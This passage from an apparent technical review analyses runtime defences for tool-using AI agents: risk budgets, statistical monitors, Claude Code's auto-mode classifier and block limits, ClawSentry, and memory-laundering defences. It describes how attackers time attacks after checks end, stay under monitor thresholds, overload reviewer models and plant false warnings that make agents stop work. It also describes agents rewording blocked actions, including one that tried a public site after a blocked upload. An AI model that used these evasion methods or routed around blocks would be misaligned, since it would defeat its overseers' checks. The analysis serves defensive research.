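Giving a model the whole conversation worked better than combining signals from it. GPT-4o-mini ranked the artificial conversations perfectly, and Qwen3Guard, a small open moderation model, had an AUC of 0.997 on the attacks written by people. This check is slower, but an agent's monitor could use it only for sessions in a middle zone like SafeDream's. The framework's use with agents is still only a sketch. Each tool call would count as a turn, and the monitor would watch for growing access to sensitive data.

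### A risk budget for the whole task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a system that adds up risk for agents that use tools. TAS gives each task a single risk budget, set at 20 points in the main tests. Before each step, it samples 200 possible outputs, estimates the risk of each in points, and takes a weighted average of roughly the riskiest 5%. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and lets the agent try another. After several failed attempts, it ends the task.

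Each step that goes ahead uses up some of the budget, and harmless steps never restore it. The deduction depends on the kind of action as well as on signs of an attack. The rule-based part of the formula deducts at least 13.2 points for an irreversible high-risk action, before a language model's rating adjusts the figure. If that were the final deduction for a payment, the invoice agent could make one payment but not two, so the budget wouldn't stop a single payment to the wrong account.

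Pan and colleagues publish false-alarm and miss rates for TAS and five other defences, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Reported false alarms (%) | Reported misses (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| TAS | 36.7 | 3.9 |
| AgentSentinel | 89.8 | 5.0 |
| GuardAgent | 65.1 | 5.0 |
| Firewalls | 47.2 | 12.7 |
| DRIFT | 69.4 | 15.8 |
| Progent | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| None | 43.3 | 47.5 |

Something is wrong with the labels, because the last row lists false alarms for an agent with no defence, which can't raise any. In every row, the "false alarms" figure is exactly 100 minus the task completion rate that Pan and colleagues report elsewhere, and the "misses" figure is the share of attacks that succeeded. The "false alarms" figure therefore mixes tasks that a defence blocked with tasks that GPT-4o would have failed anyway.

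The figures are still useful as measures of unfinished tasks and successful attacks. AgentSentinel let through few attacks but left nine out of ten tasks unfinished. TAS did best on both measures, though it used 2.34 times as much computation as an unprotected agent.

The results don't show that TAS worked because it added up risk across steps. Pan and colleagues tested TAS without its shared budget on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With Llama3-70B, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 45.5% of cases, compared with 13.95% for the full version of TAS. But 45.5% is also the rate with no defence, so removing the budget seems to have removed all of the protection. A test of whether adding up risk helps would compare the shared budget with a separate limit on each step.

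### What an alarm can guarantee

An attacker who knows about a monitor can adapt to it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, first proves that a check which ends can't limit what happens afterwards. The attacker does nothing until the system passes and then starts. Suppose an attack would cause a violation in a fraction v of later tasks, compared with a fraction p without it. If an unattacked system passes the check with probability c and then runs H unmonitored tasks, the expected number of extra violations is:

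H × (v − p) × c.

In Singh's AgentDojo test, v was about 0.5 and p was zero. With those rates, 100 later tasks and a 95% chance of passing the check, an attacker could cause 47.5 extra violations. A stricter check with the same chance of passing an unattacked system wouldn't reduce that number. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly when the check ends. A language model given hints that were 80% accurate estimated the chance that the check was over at 7% on average while the check was running and 74% afterwards, and timed its attacks accordingly.

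Singh's monitor counts violations and compares the record with a reference rate, the highest rate an operator would expect without an attack. It calculates how much better each of many higher rates would explain the record than the reference rate does, and averages the results. When the average reaches 1/α, the monitor stops the agent permanently. If there is no attack, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long monitoring continues.

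Singh also proves a limit on the harm that holds even if the attacker can see the monitor's calculations. By the time the run ends or the monitor stops it, the number of violations above the reference rate can't exceed a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the planned number of tasks. With a reference rate of 20% and α at 5%, the bound is about 22 extra violations for 100 planned tasks (22%) and 258 for 10,000 (2.6%).

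A monitor that compares the reference rate with only one higher rate lacks this protection. If the reference rate is 20% and the higher rate is 80%, a violation rate of 45% fits the reference rate slightly better. An attacker who stays at 45% may never set off the alarm, and the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

In a live test on AgentDojo, an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and current value caused an average of 3.81 violations in 24 planned tasks, compared with 12.00 without monitoring. The version of the monitor with one alternative rate allowed 4.71. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. But stopping the agent reduced the average number of tasks it ran from 24 to 12.21. Violations per task run fell from 0.50 to about 0.31, so ending runs early accounts for much of the improvement but probably not all of it.

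The guarantee depends on a trustworthy record of actual violations, which is much stronger evidence than the weak signs in Corll's experiment. In the invoice task, the first such record would be the payment to the attacker. The stop also has to be permanent. If the agent's permissions came back when a risk score expired, as they can in PRISM, an attacker could start again each time and the bound would no longer hold.

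## Claude Code and ClawSentry: blocked actions as evidence

Singh's monitor can react only after a violation. A blocked action provides evidence earlier, because it shows that a check outside the model stopped something the agent tried to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counts blocked actions and hands decisions back to the user when the count gets too high. ClawSentry, an open-source monitor for coding agents, records what each blocked action would have done and looks for further attempts to achieve the same effect.

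### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Some developers turned off all the checks so they could leave a long task running. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a safer alternative in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that unattended runs still start in manual mode.

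In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in this order and stops at the first step that applies:

1. If the user or company has written a rule for the action, Claude Code allows it, refuses it or asks the user, as the rule requires.
2. If the action only reads something or edits an ordinary file in the project folder, it goes ahead.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

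In the first step, Claude Code ignores very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. These permissions apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains that an agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, and that hostile text usually arrives in tool results. The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a value came from.

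Suppose Claude Code had a payment tool and the user asked it to pay the supplier's invoice. The classifier would receive the request and the payment call but not the email. It might allow the payment because the user asked for one, or block it because the user never named that account. It would receive the same information if the supplier were honest and the account number genuine. A rule requiring the user's confirmation before every payment would be more dependable, because it applies before the classifier.

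A specific request from the user can override some of the classifier's blocks. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. By default, no request can authorise sending private data to an outsider. To send it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A user can also reduce the agent's permissions during a session by saying, for example, "don't push until I review". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the review has happened. Unlike a written rule against pushing, this restriction exists only in the conversation, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose it when it shortens a long conversation to save space. The agent could then regain the permission without anyone deciding to restore it.

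Auto mode also has a small exposure trigger. When the classifier lets a sandboxed command contact a website, Claude Code reuses that decision for later connections to the same site until new content enters the conversation. It then checks the site again.

### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do next.

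After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. The blocks are the evidence that triggers deferral. The agent keeps its tools, but risky actions now need approval from a person instead of the classifier.

Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total number of blocks accumulates through the session and resets only when it reaches twenty and causes a pause, so it can catch an agent whose blocked attempts are scattered among allowed actions. Users can't change either limit.

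Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. In Claude Code, unlike Prudentia, approving one action lets the classifier decide on later ones again, even though whatever led to the blocks may still be in the context. The risk is smaller than with Dongol's email-handling agent, because the classifier still reviews each risky call.

In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit, since there was nobody to ask. By September, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and let the agent keep working if the run had no way to ask a person. The limits therefore no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps trying, and only the check on each action can block what it tries.

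The agent can't bypass the classifier by starting a helper. The classifier reviews the task before the helper starts, then each of the helper's risky actions, and finally the helper's full action history. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the helper's results, with a warning attached.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes, but a block works the same way when prompt injection or a misaligned model caused the action. AI control researchers also study deferring to a trusted model or a person when the agent itself may be untrustworthy.

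### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
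| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 52 overreaching actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

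In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

These miss rates matter more when an agent can keep trying. If the classifier had an independent 5.7% chance of missing each data-theft attempt, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%. In twenty attempts, it would be 69%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one, but the calculation shows why limiting attempts is useful.

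In one later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. In another, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so this test could show little benefit from auto mode.

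### Why false blocks come in runs

The limits of three and twenty are meant to keep one false block from interrupting the user. Suppose a session has 100 calls, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

Three in a row could start at any of the first 98 calls, so the chance of that is roughly:

98 × 0.004³ ≈ 0.000006, or 6 in a million.

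On these figures, a third of such sessions would have a false block, but a pause after three blocks in a row would almost always mean that something was wrong.

In practice, false blocks aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can cause several of them. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it. If a task requires uploading files to the company's own storage, the classifier may block the upload as a leak. If the agent then tries another way to reach that storage, the classifier may block that for the same reason. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that repeated blocks for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks information about it.

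A little clustering changes the result a great deal. Suppose the overall rate of false blocks stays at 0.4%, but each one has a 50% chance of leading straight to another. The chance of three in a row somewhere in 100 calls is then about 5%, thousands of times higher than before. Three blocks in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than the first calculation suggests. (An attacker may also cause blocks deliberately.)

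Long sessions can reach the other limit, on total blocks, even if false blocks don't cluster. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would average twenty false blocks in 5,000 calls. Unlike PRISM's risk score, the total doesn't fall over time.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include a block even if none of the actions were dangerous. Interpreting the reported figure therefore requires knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

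A user can prevent repeated false blocks by adding the destination to a list of trusted systems. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft this list. Entries also apply to later sessions, so a mistaken entry lasts longer than a mistaken approval. The classifier ignores such lists in the project's folder, because an attacker could publish a project with their own server on the list.

### Whether the person who takes over judges well

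In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The same announcement describes a direct test of people's judgment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect.

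The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The published figures give the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The left-hand column is the most relevant to a pause, because the user must then decide on the kind of action the classifier has been blocking. Testers approved 800 of those 937 dangerous commands, or 85%. In Claude Code, such an approval would also switch auto mode back on.

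Testers also became less attentive with use. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Auto mode shows users fewer prompts, which may help them take each one seriously. Real users would also have seen notices about earlier blocks, whereas the testers had no sign that a classifier objected. Both differences could make real users more careful, but the testers failed to block most dangerous commands even early in a session.

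The study has several limits. The testers worked in an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Each saw only one dangerous command, and the commands were obviously dangerous, so auto mode's 89% may not apply to subtler ones. The comparison counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify changing the default.

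Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because users chose their own mode and some save manual review for riskier work. For example, an engineer Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on live company systems.

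Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing careful review of high-stakes changes with auto mode. The testers' results suggest that people rarely review routine approvals this carefully, but don't show that a specialist checking one important change would do as badly.

### Asking for approval in tainted sessions

An exposure trigger can also lead to an approval request before any check has blocked an action. Aljumaily and colleagues included this method in their November 2026 simulation, in which a compromised model wore down a tiring reviewer. They rated each tool from 0 to 10 for the harm it could do. Writing a file scored 3, sending an email 5, and running a shell command 8.

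Their strictest monitor limits each tool to what the user's task requires. Against a fully compromised model, it prevented all severe actions, but 23.1% of attacks achieved something unauthorised, such as putting false figures in a report the agent was allowed to write. The severity of the worst action in each run averaged 0.69.

Requiring a person's approval for tools rated 8 or higher made no difference, because the monitor had already stopped those attacks. When the software also required approval for tools rated 3 or higher in a tainted session, successful attacks fell to 8.7% and average severity to 0.26. The second rule added 0.57 approval requests per harmless task and lowered the task completion rate by 0.8 percentage points. If the taint marks failed completely, average severity returned to 0.69 but rose no further, because the monitor didn't depend on the marks.

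The benefit depends on the simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a harmful request is:

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ.

L is the average number of requests per harmless task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made. With L at 0.57, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful requests at first, 52% when k is 5 and 36% when k is 10. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% near the start of a session. The tasks differ, but a reviewer who caught as small a share as those testers did would prevent much less of the harm than the reviewer in the simulation does.

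### ClawSentry's memory of denied effects

Claude Code counts all blocks equally, so three false blocks on unrelated commands lead to the same pause as three blocked attempts to send out one secret file. *ClawSentry*, published in August 2026, describes a monitor that also records what the agent was trying to achieve. The monitor works with Claude Code and three other coding agents.

After a refusal, an agent may pursue the same goal by rewording the command, splitting the work into several steps or using a different tool. A monitor that judges each call separately may not detect that these attempts serve a goal it has already refused.

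ClawSentry therefore describes a call by its effect, mainly the action and its target. A shell command and a file tool call that would delete the same password file have the same effect. When ClawSentry refuses a dangerous call, it stores that call's effect for the rest of the session and compares later calls with it before any other review.

Fixed rules handle exact repeats and clear matches. In less certain cases, a language model judges whether the new call is a follow-up to a refused one. The model can't block the call. If it finds a match, ClawSentry passes the call to a more thorough reviewer with read-only access to files and the session's history.

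In the first section's notation, each refusal removes one effect from A, along with every route to it that ClawSentry recognises. This is narrower than blocking a tool, but it may block the effect more completely, since another tool may have the same effect, as in Takashita's audit.

In the invoice task, ClawSentry's memory would help only after an action had been blocked. If a person or a rule blocked the payment to the changed account, ClawSentry could recognise a later attempt to pay that account through another tool.

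### The six-part score

ClawSentry also calculates a risk score for each call from six parts:

- D1: how dangerous the tool is
- D2: how sensitive the target is
- D3: how dangerous the command looks
- D4: how many high-risk decisions the session has had recently
- D5: how little the operator trusts the agent and its workspace
- D6: how strong the signs of prompt injection are

With weights a, b and c, and a number λ that sets the importance of injection, the score S is:

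B = a × max(D1, D2, D3) + b × D4 + c × D5

S = B × (1 + λ × D6 / 3).

The formula uses only the highest of D1, D2 and D3 because they often describe the same danger. For instance, a command that deletes a password file would score highly on all three. D6 multiplies the total, so signs of injection raise the score more when the action is already risky.

As an invented example, suppose each part ranges from 0 to 3, with a = 0.5, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The table compares a shell command that reads a secret key with a harmless file read. D5 is 1 throughout.

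| Call | Highest of D1 to D3 | D4 | D6 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads a secret key in a quiet session | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Reads a secret key after several high-risk decisions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.30 |
| The same, with strong signs of injection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.45 |
| Harmless read, with the same history and signs | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.20 |

The score helps decide how closely to review a call, but it doesn't determine the verdict. Fixed rules handle clear cases, a language model reviews uncertain ones, and the more thorough reviewer handles the rest. In one set of runs, 1,036 of 8,310 events reached the language model and 114 reached the thorough reviewer. D4 falls when old events expire from its window, as PRISM's score does, but the record of denied effects doesn't depend on that window.

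### ClawSentry's test results

Most of ClawSentry's tests involve malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. ClawSentry reviews a skill before its first use and can refuse it. On SkillsSafety, a benchmark with 155 cases, attacks succeeded against five unprotected agents in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases. With ClawSentry, they succeeded in 9.1% to 15.0%.

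When both the task and the skill were harmless, agents finished 98.7% of tasks with ClawSentry and 100% without it. When the skill was malicious, ClawSentry lowered completion rates on SkillsSafety by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points.

In a smaller comparison with 60 cases, the agent without a defence finished 50.0% of tasks with a clean skill and 31.7% with a malicious one. With the malicious skill and ClawSentry, it finished 25.0%. The attack therefore caused most of the drop, and ClawSentry accounted for the last 6.7 points. These runs had no person to ask, so the software treated every deferral as a refusal. A person might have approved some of those actions.

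One experiment tested the memory of denied effects separately by removing one component at a time, using 60 SkillsSafety cases with OpenAI's Codex agent. The totals differ because runs that failed for technical reasons are excluded. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks finished |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full ClawSentry | 7 of 55 (12.7%) | 14 of 55 (25.5%) |
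| Without memory of denied effects | 11 of 57 (19.3%) | 17 of 57 (29.8%) |
| Without review of new skills | 14 of 59 (23.7%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |

Removing the memory raised the attack success rate by 6.6 percentage points, but that is only four more attacks. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point decrease to a 20-point increase, so the memory may help, but this test doesn't establish that it does. The agent also finished three more tasks without the memory, which is too small a difference to interpret. The comparison left D4 in place, so it doesn't measure the value of adding up a session's risk.

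The benchmarks' attacks weren't designed to defeat ClawSentry. An attacker who knew its rules could look for wording that they don't catch, or try to mislead the reviewing models. The reviewers can't take actions themselves, which limits the damage they could do directly, but a misled reviewer could still let a harmful call through.

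## Attacks that exploit the trigger

An attacker who knows how a trigger works can try to avoid it, or can set it off on purpose so that the agent can't do its job. Triggers also fire by mistake, and where attacks are rare, most agents that lose permissions will not have been attacked.

### How often a trigger is right

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and attackers target 10 of them. A trigger catches 9 of the 10 attacks, but it also fires in 1% of the other 9,990 sessions, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 reductions (8%) are justified. In general:

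Share of reductions that are justified = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of sessions under attack, T is the share of attacks that the trigger catches, and F is the share of harmless sessions in which it fires. Catching all ten attacks would raise the result only to 9%, while cutting false triggers from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about intrusion detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well such software can work.

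Tests on agents also show that most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. One had a seemingly good AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. Changing only the proportion of difficult cases among the harmless sessions moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which makes a detector's alerts look far more reliable than they would be in use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar drop for a prompt injection detector, from 89.3% of alerts being correct when one text in ten was an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

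False alarms also add up over a session, because an agent reads many tool results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless results from AgentDojo's tasks. One flagged 30.1% of the results, and 69.1% of the tasks contained at least one flagged result. Another classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. The best detector flagged nothing on AgentDojo and 0.7% of results on a second benchmark. Even at that rate, a session with 100 results would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm if the mistakes were independent.

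An exposure trigger does worse on this measure. If all 10,000 sessions involve outside mail, it fires in every one, and 0.1% of the reductions coincide with an attack. But the disruption it causes is easier to predict, because a designer knows which tasks involve outside text and can plan for the agent to do without certain tools. False alarms from an evidence trigger interrupt tasks that nobody expected to be a problem.

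### How severe the first response should be

A reduction is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance of an attack, is greater than the harm the interruption causes, multiplied by the chance that there is no attack. With 9 justified reductions in 109, the harm prevented has to be more than 11 times the harm from the interruption.

In the invoice task, the agent could hold the £4,200 payment for two minutes while the user checks the account number, or the software could end the session and discard an hour's work. Either might be worth it to avoid losing £4,200, but holding the payment prevents the same loss with much less disruption. The first response to a suspicious event should therefore stop only the irreversible action and let the agent continue with work that can be undone.

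Permission reductions should also be easy to reverse, since 11 out of 12 in this example are mistakes. If reversing one requires calling an administrator, users will look for ways to switch the trigger off. Asking the user is quicker, but a person who sees 11 harmless requests for every hostile one may approve them all out of habit.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer systems. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes detection useless, so it proposes policies of waiting before responding. For an agent, waiting is safe only if consequential actions are delayed too, because the invoice attack needs just one call.

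### Making an agent lose its tools

An outsider may want the agent to fail. A competitor could try to stop a company's agent from answering customers, or a supplier in a dispute could try to delay payments to everyone else.

Exposure triggers make these attacks easy, because the outsider only has to get the agent to read something, and an ordinary email is enough. A scanner for hostile content can't screen out the email, because it contains nothing hostile. The damage is greatest where outside text is rare, such as when a stranger comments on a project that otherwise contains only trusted files. An agent that answers outside mail all day loses little from one more email, because it already works without the tools that the trigger would remove.

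Some designs in earlier sections limit the damage. FIDES can keep the text in a hidden variable, ELBA can send a helper to read it, and Prudentia tries to finish the restricted calls first. All three help only if the agent doesn't need to read the text itself before it acts.

To set off an evidence trigger, an outsider has to write something that looks like an attack, but the agent doesn't have to fall for it. The text may expose the outsider, and a filter may remove it before the agent reads it. But if the text raises a score for the whole session, one message can affect unrelated work. Removing the suspicious message and leaving the agent's tools alone would do less harm, unless the outsider had added the suspicious text to a document the agent needs.

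Researchers first measured this kind of denial of service on chatbots in 2024. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), a revised version of that work, studies safeguards that reject unsafe requests. The attacker makes the safeguard reject harmless requests by inserting a short piece of text into the template that a user's software adds to each request. The researchers used a program to search for such text and tested it on ordinary questions and on programming, maths and reasoning tasks.

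An attacker who knew the inner workings of Llama Guard 3, an openly available safeguard, could make it block more than 97% of safe requests with about 30 characters. The attack blocked less than 16% when the attacker could only send queries to GPT-4o. Two existing countermeasures made the attack less effective, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones. The tests used older models, and the attacker first had to tamper with the user's software, but an agent is easier to reach because it fetches outside text itself.

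In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested agents in November 2026. The attacker takes material that the agent has to read, such as a document, and adds a false warning that the work is on hold. The warning is marked as from an unverified source, and the official records show no hold. Xiao ran 51 tasks with and without the warning, first under the usual instructions and then under instructions to stop at any sign of risk. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent finished without the warning but failed with it.

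| Model | Usual instructions | Cautious instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Under both sets of instructions, Gemini finished 96% of the tasks that had no warning, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4's figures are harder to interpret because the cautious instructions also made it fail more of these tasks.

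In these tests the model itself decided to stop, and no software took its tools away. The results still matter for the mildest response to a trigger, which is to warn the model. A warning to stop if anything looks risky could help an attacker who wants the model to stop. PRISM's warning not to obey instructions in fetched content is less likely to have that effect.

Xiao also tried labeling each record with its source and telling the agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping. On 15 document tasks with a false warning, this raised completion from 13–33% under the cautious instructions to 73–100%. Forging the source label made little difference there, because the agents could still check the official record. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's completion rose only from 31% to 38%. The publishing tests also included seven tasks with genuinely confidential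 data, which GPT-5.4 leaked in three, compared with two under the usual instructions. That difference means little with so few tasks, but the method didn't prevent leaks.

The false warning could not affect another 12 tasks because their tools discarded the free text that would have carried it. If a tool returns only the fields a task needs, an outsider has fewer ways to set off either kind of trigger, though an exposure trigger may still fire on those fields.

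### When a check fails

An attacker can also try to disable the check. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) overloaded the model that reviewed a shopping agent's actions until that model timed out. The agent finished five of ten tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, it finished six if the software allowed unreviewed actions and three if the software blocked them.

If the agent continues while the check is down, the attacker gets actions that nobody has reviewed, and if it stops, the attacker has denied service. But the policy can differ by action. The invoice agent could keep reading files and comparing amounts, and hold the payment until the check works again or the user confirms it. The attacker could still delay payments, but couldn't use the failure to redirect one.

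Evidence triggers are more exposed to this kind of attack because they often depend on a scanner or a second model. An exposure trigger only needs to look up where the text came from, which is fast. It fails instead when a source has no label and the software has to fall back on a default.

### Winning permissions back

An attacker who wants the agent to act has to avoid setting off the trigger. Against a risk score, the attacker can keep each event within the range that CUSUM ignores, or wait for earlier signals to expire, as they do in PRISM. An exposure trigger has no score to stay under, and time alone doesn't make a source trustworthy, so the attacker has to plant text in a source the designer trusts or get the system to treat untrusted text as trusted later.

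In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (June 2026), Louck calls the second approach laundering and describes three forms of it. The agent may summarize hostile text and later treat the summary as its own note, as in ClawMMU's example. A trusted tool may repeat the text. Or the attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

If D(x) is the authority that a defence gives to a stored item x, and t is any series of these changes, the defence is non-malleable when:

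D(t(x)) ≤ D(x), for every x and every t.

When the agent stores an item, Louck's design, TMA-NM, records the item's origin based on the channel it arrived through, not its content. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if the call included untrusted text. Rewording, repeating or copying an item can therefore never give it more authority.

An untrusted value can affect a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves the exact action with a single-use permission. The sources must have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative areas, and not draw on the same underlying data.

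For the invoice, the company's supplier register and the bank could together confirm the account number. A second email from the supplier, or a statement in the invoice that the bank had verified the number, would not count as confirmation. If only one source can confirm the number, the user has to approve the payment, and that approval becomes invalid if the payee or amount changes. The decision lets the agent act on the account number, but the rest of the untrusted text stays untrusted.

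Louck tested the design with eight models. Without a defence, agents took the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts in each of four categories (direct attacks and the three forms of laundering) succeeded, and the agents could still take every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test without the option of confirmation, still no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

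Louck also simulated attackers who controlled some of the trusted sources. Attacks failed with one compromised source. With two independent ones, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third confirmation reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources came from the same administrative area, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the software counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one.

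The proof and the tests assume that the system identifies each source correctly. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources exist for everyday actions, and when they don't exist, the design relies on the user's judgment. Confirmation can raise an item's authority but not lower it, so a company that later withdrew an account number would need another way to cancel it.

An evidence trigger has no obvious equivalent to confirming an account number against two registers, because no register can confirm that a suspicious session is harmless. A designer could apply Louck's rule to the values in each action and use the risk score only to decide how closely to check them.

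### What a refusal reveals

A refused call returns no data, but the refusal itself can reveal information. If the software returns "not permitted" for a protected file and "not found" for one that doesn't exist, an agent can learn that a file exists without opening it. An agent under an attacker's influence could then disclose this in a later message. Data labels may miss the leak because no labeled secret entered the context. FIDES's strict rule would still block the message if the agent had read the attacker's text, but the looser rule for messages in the AgentDojo experiment might not.

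*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) proposes a monitor called ARM that keeps refused actions in its record of the session. ARM can't detect whether a refusal influenced the model's next choice, so it treats every refusal as an influence. It links each refused action to the next tool call and blocks any call it can trace back to a refusal.

Chinaei tested ARM on three handwritten attacks, only one of which involved a refusal. ARM blocked all three, while a simple baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all. Each decision took less than a millisecond. Chinaei didn't test ARM with a live model or measure how often it would block harmless calls, and acknowledges that it can miss a leak that comes several steps after the refusal.

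False blocks could be a serious problem. Taken literally, ARM's published algorithm treats the block on the second call as a new refusal, so it would also block the third call and every call after it. An outsider who could cause one refusal might therefore stop the agent completely. ARM would also block the safer method that Claude Code tells an agent to look for after a refusal. If the rule applied only to calls that send data outside, the agent could carry on with other work.

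A simpler precaution is to give the agent the same answer whether a record is missing or forbidden, and keep the reason in a log that only the operator can read. This matters more for evidence triggers than for exposure triggers. An attacker who sees a refusal from an exposure trigger learns that the agent has read outside text, which they probably knew already. A refusal from an evidence trigger may show that the scanner recognised the attack, and the attacker can then reword the text and try again.
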